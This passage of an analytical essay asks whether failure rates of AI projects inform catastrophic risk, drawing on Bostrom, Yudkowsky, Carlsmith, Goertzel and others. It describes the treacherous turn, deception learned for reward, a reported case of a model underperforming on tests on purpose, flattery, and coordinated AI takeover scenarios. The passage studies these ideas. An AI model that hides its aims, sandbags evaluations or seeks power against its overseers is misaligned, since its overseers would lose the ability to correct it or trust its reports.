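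Davidson ran into a similar difficulty. His best data was on famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. But he considered this the least informative of his four comparisons because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. There are usually too few cases that closely resemble a new project to estimate a success rate from them.

One weakness of the early AI projects as a reference class is that historians have concentrated on a few elite laboratories that made large promises to military funders, and large promises are harder to keep. The wider field looked healthier. According to the Communications of the ACM column, membership of the main American society for AI researchers almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, a period that people often describe as a bad time for AI.

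The record also tends to make AI projects look less successful than they were, because people stop thinking of the successes as AI. The first chess programs could barely finish a game, but a phone can now beat a grandmaster. In 1968, researchers trying to steer a robot called Shakey published a route-finding method that became standard. Haigh remarks in Communications of the ACM that people have responded to such achievements by agreeing that chess and route planning don't require intelligence.

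Another objection is that the goals were too vague to test. Simon's forecast had a date but no agreed way to check whether a machine could replace an executive. First systems sometimes succeeded when the goal was specific, as when the Logic Theorist proved its theorems and Eurisko won its first tournament. The failure rate may therefore reflect how ambitious the goals were more than how hard it is to get a new system right.

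The failures of early ambitious AI projects provide almost no evidence about how often a modern training run fails, mainly because these projects didn't train large models. Most relied on rules that people wrote by hand, so they couldn't diverge or have a loss spike, and their makers could repair one rule without starting again. They also had no equivalent of the scaling laws that let developers forecast a large model's loss from small ones.

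These objections rule out using the early projects to calculate a rate, but the projects can still count against a confident expectation of success. Suppose a developer thinks there is only a 5% chance that its new model will fall well short of its goals. It also accepts a one in five chance that the early projects are the better guide, and that on their record the chance of falling short is 90%. Its overall estimate should then be

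0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%,

more than four times its original figure. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a doubtful analogy can matter a good deal to someone who starts out very confident. For a developer that already expected a 40% chance of failure, the same analogy would raise the estimate only to 50%.

The warning applies best to goals well beyond anything a team has tested. Newell, Simon and Lenat were exceptionally able researchers, and each had a working program that seemed to justify the next step. A developer with a good small model is in a similar position, but can now check some of its assumptions with trial runs before committing to the full training run.

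## Arguments from failure rates to catastrophic risk

People draw opposite conclusions about catastrophic risk from the belief that first attempts usually fail, though a failure rate alone supports neither conclusion. Some find it reassuring, because a system that doesn't work can't do much harm, and a long series of failures would give developers time to learn. Others find it alarming, because they doubt that people who keep making mistakes will avoid one when a system is powerful enough for a mistake to be fatal.

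### Benign and malignant failures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls a failure benign if it leaves people free to try again. He expects many benign failures, such as a project running out of money or its system never becoming very capable. A malignant failure kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, says that nobody gets a second try after a malignant failure, and that the project must already have succeeded at a great deal, because only an extraordinarily competent system could do so much damage.

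A malignant failure, in Bostrom's sense, leaves no chance to try again. At most one can happen, so nobody can estimate their rate by counting them. Every known training failure has been benign by his definition, including those that produced misaligned models.

Bostrom's examples of malignant failure involve a system that pursues its stated goal too well. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. One told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain of its count, and might keep building computers to check it.

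Whether an error makes an AI system useless or dangerous depends partly on where the error occurs. *Superintelligence 12* compares two mistakes someone could make with a satellite navigation device. If a driver enters the wrong address, the device competently guides the driver to the wrong place. If someone wires the device incorrectly, it probably won't work at all.

AI training can fail because of faults in the training process or errors in the goal. The abandoned runs in the training logs had process faults, such as problems with rounding and random seeds, and the models learned badly or not at all. OpenAI's 2019 sign error was in the goal, and the model learned that goal well. A high rate of process faults is therefore poor evidence of how often developers get the goal wrong.

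### Whether failures give warning

The reassuring argument is that developers will probably build many defective systems before they build a dangerous one, because large programs rarely work the first time and a very capable AI system needs many things to go right. Some of the weak systems may also have bad aims and pursue them clumsily, like the Eurisko rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. Developers would notice, fix the problem and know what to look for next time.

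People who are more worried accept that there will be many duds, but argue that if developers make so many mistakes that most of their systems don't work, the first one that does work probably still contains plenty of mistakes. The developers will have had to fix the ones that stopped it from working, but nothing will have forced them to correct its aims.

An invented example shows what each side has to assume. Suppose half of all teams are careful, half are careless, and outsiders can't tell which is which.

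- A careful team has a 50% chance of producing a capable system on each attempt, and 10% of its capable systems are misaligned.
- A careless team has a 10% chance on each attempt, and 70% of its capable systems are misaligned.

In this case, a capable system is more likely to be misaligned if it follows a string of failures. If a team's first attempt produces a capable system, the team is probably careful, and the chance that the system is misaligned is 20%. If the first capable system comes after nine failures, the team is almost certainly careless, and the chance is about 69%.

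But the example assumes that teams learn nothing from failures. If they learn enough from each one to cut the chance of misalignment by a fifth, the 69% falls to about 9% after nine failures.

The reassuring argument therefore works only if developers learn about a system's aims from early failures. Most failures in the training logs instead revealed software bugs and problems with number formats and learning rates. The GPT-4o update that flattered users was a more useful warning because it revealed a problem with what OpenAI was rewarding.

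### Separating ability from aims

Both arguments are easier to judge after splitting the risk into two parts:

P(capable and misaligned) = P(capable) × P(misaligned given capable).

This equation is true by definition. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a capable system, and the second is the share of capable systems that are misaligned. The overall failure rate does not determine either factor, because it also includes systems that are merely weak or broken. The table uses invented numbers, and the overall failure rate in it is always 90%.

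| Capable | Misaligned, among capable systems | Capable and misaligned, among all attempts | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A low failure rate would be more informative than a high one, because if only 5% of attempts failed in any way, at most 5% could produce a capable misaligned system. That limit holds only if the count includes misalignment that tests missed, and current tests can miss a lot.

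A low chance of producing a capable system on each attempt mostly delays the risk, because developers try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one capable system. If a fifth of capable systems are misaligned, the chance that those 20 attempts produce at least one capable, misaligned system is about 33%.

The word "capable" also means different things in the training records and in the arguments about catastrophe. In the records, a model is capable if it is as able as its developers intended. A system would need far more ability than that to defeat a determined human effort to stop it. The training records therefore provide no estimate of either factor for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

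Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a similarly structured argument, whose premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise requires more than misalignment, since a misaligned system might fail to destroy humanity or never try. None of the misaligned models that developers have disclosed caused a catastrophe, so at present levels of ability misalignment rarely, if ever, leads to one. The worry is that it will do so more often as systems become more powerful.

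Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level systems, reviews Bostrom's book and related work in *Superintelligence* (2015). He accepts that the arguments about AI's dangers have some logical foundation, but complains that people often discuss them as if they showed that terrible outcomes were likely, when they show only that such outcomes are possible. This seems a fair criticism of Bostrom's examples, which illustrate how a goal can go wrong but don't indicate how often it will.

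### Whether weak systems reveal their aims

Early failures are less useful as warnings if a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak. Bostrom calls this possibility the treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on a website for alignment researchers, explains that the system may have a reason to appear friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, and that this reason disappears once it can resist them.

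Mindermann (2022) and his co-authors argue that very capable systems trained like today's models could learn to act deceptively because deception earns more reward, and could appear aligned when they are not. In that case, we would expect good test results from a badly misaligned system as well as from a well-aligned one.

Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because keeping up a set of lies quickly becomes complicated. On this view, which some people call the "sordid stumble", a misaligned system would reveal its misalignment before it became dangerous.

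The disagreement is largely about whether a system would have a motive to hide its aims long before it could hide them well. If so, developers should catch it or one of its predecessors, but they may not if the motive and the ability develop together. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly did badly on some tests on purpose. The detection of this behavior supports Goertzel, although developers can't count any cases they miss.

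A treacherous turn can also happen without lying. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first the best way to do this is to be helpful and earn money. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more completely. The system might never have hidden anything, because the harmful option didn't exist when developers tested it. Goertzel's point that lying is difficult doesn't apply in that case.

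### The first critical try

People who worry about these possibilities often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that an error could be impossible to correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended this idea for many years. His latest statement of it, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), draws on space probes and war. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system far more able than any human.)

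NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could fix problems after it reached Mars. The lander worked there for six years. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a way to correct errors can itself fail, as it did here, leaving engineers as unable to fix the lander as if it had never accepted updates.

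Mars Observer, launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, disappeared three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test parts on the ground, but no ground test would have reproduced 11 months of leakage in zero gravity.

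Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line as an example. France built these fortifications along its borders after the First World War. It had learned from that war, but its commanders expected an advance through the Ardennes forest to take long enough for them to respond. In 1940 German forces got through faster than they expected, and France had no chance to rebuild its defences and try again.

Yudkowsky applies these cases to AI by arguing that any plan for surviving a superintelligence must rest on experiments that people can survive, which means experiments on weaker systems that couldn't kill everyone if they tried. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a person who would steal the billion may still repay the ten.

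That comparison makes his case better than the space probes do, because a probe has no motive to behave differently in a test. But these examples show only that a single try can go wrong, not how often it does. Viking 1 itself landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars. Germany's attack through the Ardennes also worked, though Germany couldn't have tried again after a disastrous defeat. The odds of success depend both on whether people can retry and on how well they understand the problem.

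### Different kinds of takeover capacity

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poisoning is so unlikely. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

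Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain this advantage.

| Type of advantage | What it means | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over by itself | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
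| Coordination | A group of agents could take over by working together, and is able to do so | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if a group of agents all sought power within a short period, even without cooperating | Harder still, because stopping the agents from communicating isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term version, because people have time to notice and respond |

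In the correlated cases, a shared event could prompt many agents to act. For example, a war might make it easier to seize power, or one agent's attempt might encourage others.

A failure rate usually refers to one training run, but a takeover might require several misaligned agents. If it required ten, and each independently had a 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten were misaligned would be about one in ten million. If all ten were copies of one model with the same fault, that chance could be as high as 20%. Even if all ten were misaligned, a catastrophe would require them to seek power in ways that left humans unable to recover.

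A critical try also doesn't have to happen during a first attempt at training. A group of AI agents could gain enough power to take over because companies and armies gave existing models more control, without any developer starting a new training run. Carlsmith adds that people might not know when a critical try was happening, and that more could follow even if the first went well.

### How much the lessons carry over

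Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2019 experiment with the sign error, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in a reply to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, he objected that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. Samuel Marks, who later led the Anthropic audit of a model with a hidden objective, argued that the phrase "first critical try" makes earlier, safer trials seem less important than they are. He wrote that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

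Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith mainly about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still hold for very powerful ones. He says he never claimed that people could learn nothing from weaker systems, and the other three don't claim that such lessons are guaranteed to be enough.

The risk can depend heavily on how much of the improvement achieved in weak systems carries over to the first system that could take over. Suppose that 70% of systems would be misaligned without special effort, and that trial and error reduces this to 5% among weak systems. If 90% of that improvement carries over, the first system that could take over has an 11.5% chance of being misaligned. If half carries over, the chance is 37.5%, and if a tenth does, it is 63.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

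In an earlier debate, Yudkowsky gave a rough count of his own. He imagined that two dozen things change between systems whose failures people can survive and those whose failures they can't. Twelve of these changes show up early, and researchers foresee six more and test for them. The other six are surprises that cause a third of the researchers' solutions to fail, which he concluded would kill everyone.

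Another participant objected that this conclusion assumes every safeguard is necessary. If six independent safeguards each have a two in three chance of surviving the change, the chance that all six survive is 9%. But if any one of them is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of success is 99.9%. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they survive or fail together, the chance of success is 67% whether one or all are needed. The number of safeguards therefore matters less than whether they can fail for the same reason.

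Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research disputes the count on different grounds. He argues that anyone who points out that people can test a safety method only on systems that couldn't take over must also explain why the ability to take over would make the method fail. In his view, the main reason would be that the AI system is already working against its developers and waiting for an opportunity. If developers could rule that out beforehand, they would have much less reason to expect trouble when the opportunity came. I find this the most useful framing of the disagreement because it turns a vague worry about new conditions into something researchers can study, though the audits so far suggest that ruling out a hidden aim is hard.

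Experiments on current models give mixed evidence about whether findings from smaller models hold for larger ones. Results from small models predicted GPT-4's loss well, but AliceAI's small models showed no sign of the instability in its larger one. The repairs that Anthropic's agents devised for alignment failures carried over to somewhat larger models. Yudkowsky cares most about the change to models capable of taking over, and none of these tests covers it because every model involved was too weak to do so.

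### Whether safety measures make the first failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could be dangerous because they postpone failure until AI is more powerful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

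Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that people should expect AI to have reached at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

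The argument doesn't condemn safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure today would kill 20,000 people and that the toll doubles every year. A measure that delays the failure by five years raises the toll to 640,000. To reduce the expected number of deaths, the measure would also need at least a 97% chance of preventing the failure altogether. If the toll grew by only 10% a year, a 38% chance would be enough. The conclusion depends heavily on how certain failure is and how quickly the damage grows.

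The philosophers consider three kinds of reply:

- **Optimism** rejects the first premise. Optimists hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect reliability is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased the danger, a brief period in which the danger was ahead could be disastrous.
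- **Mitigation** rejects the second premise. It aims to limit the damage, like a net below the climber. The philosophers think this faces the same obstacles, and that it may also delay failures. They concede that some measures do both jobs. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber to go higher but could also slow her fall.
- **Holism** looks beyond the first failure. People might learn from it, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. The philosophers reply that their reasoning applies again to each later climb, and that the benefits are very uncertain.

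Holism seems to me the most promising reply, because the argument compares only first failures. In the example above, suppose there would be a failure now and another in each of the next five years without the safety measure. Together they would kill 1.26 million people, about twice as many as the single postponed failure. Withholding the measure makes sense only if an early, smaller disaster would stop development or at least make later disasters much less likely.

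Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still right if the other attacks will happen anyway. They answer that later AI disasters aren't certain, and that a small one might lead people to prevent a larger one. It might, but the incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 led to pauses in some training and did not end development. Those incidents are only weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster, since they were much less serious than the ones the philosophers have in mind.

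In *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, an online discussion of the paper, one person accepts that the criticism applies to their own alignment proposals, but notes that developers seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods, which suggests that withholding safety measures wouldn't stop them. Another objects that the paper overlooks a pause in development, the main measure that Yudkowsky and others propose. Chalk is a poor analogy for a pause, because a pause would stop AI from becoming more powerful while it lasted.
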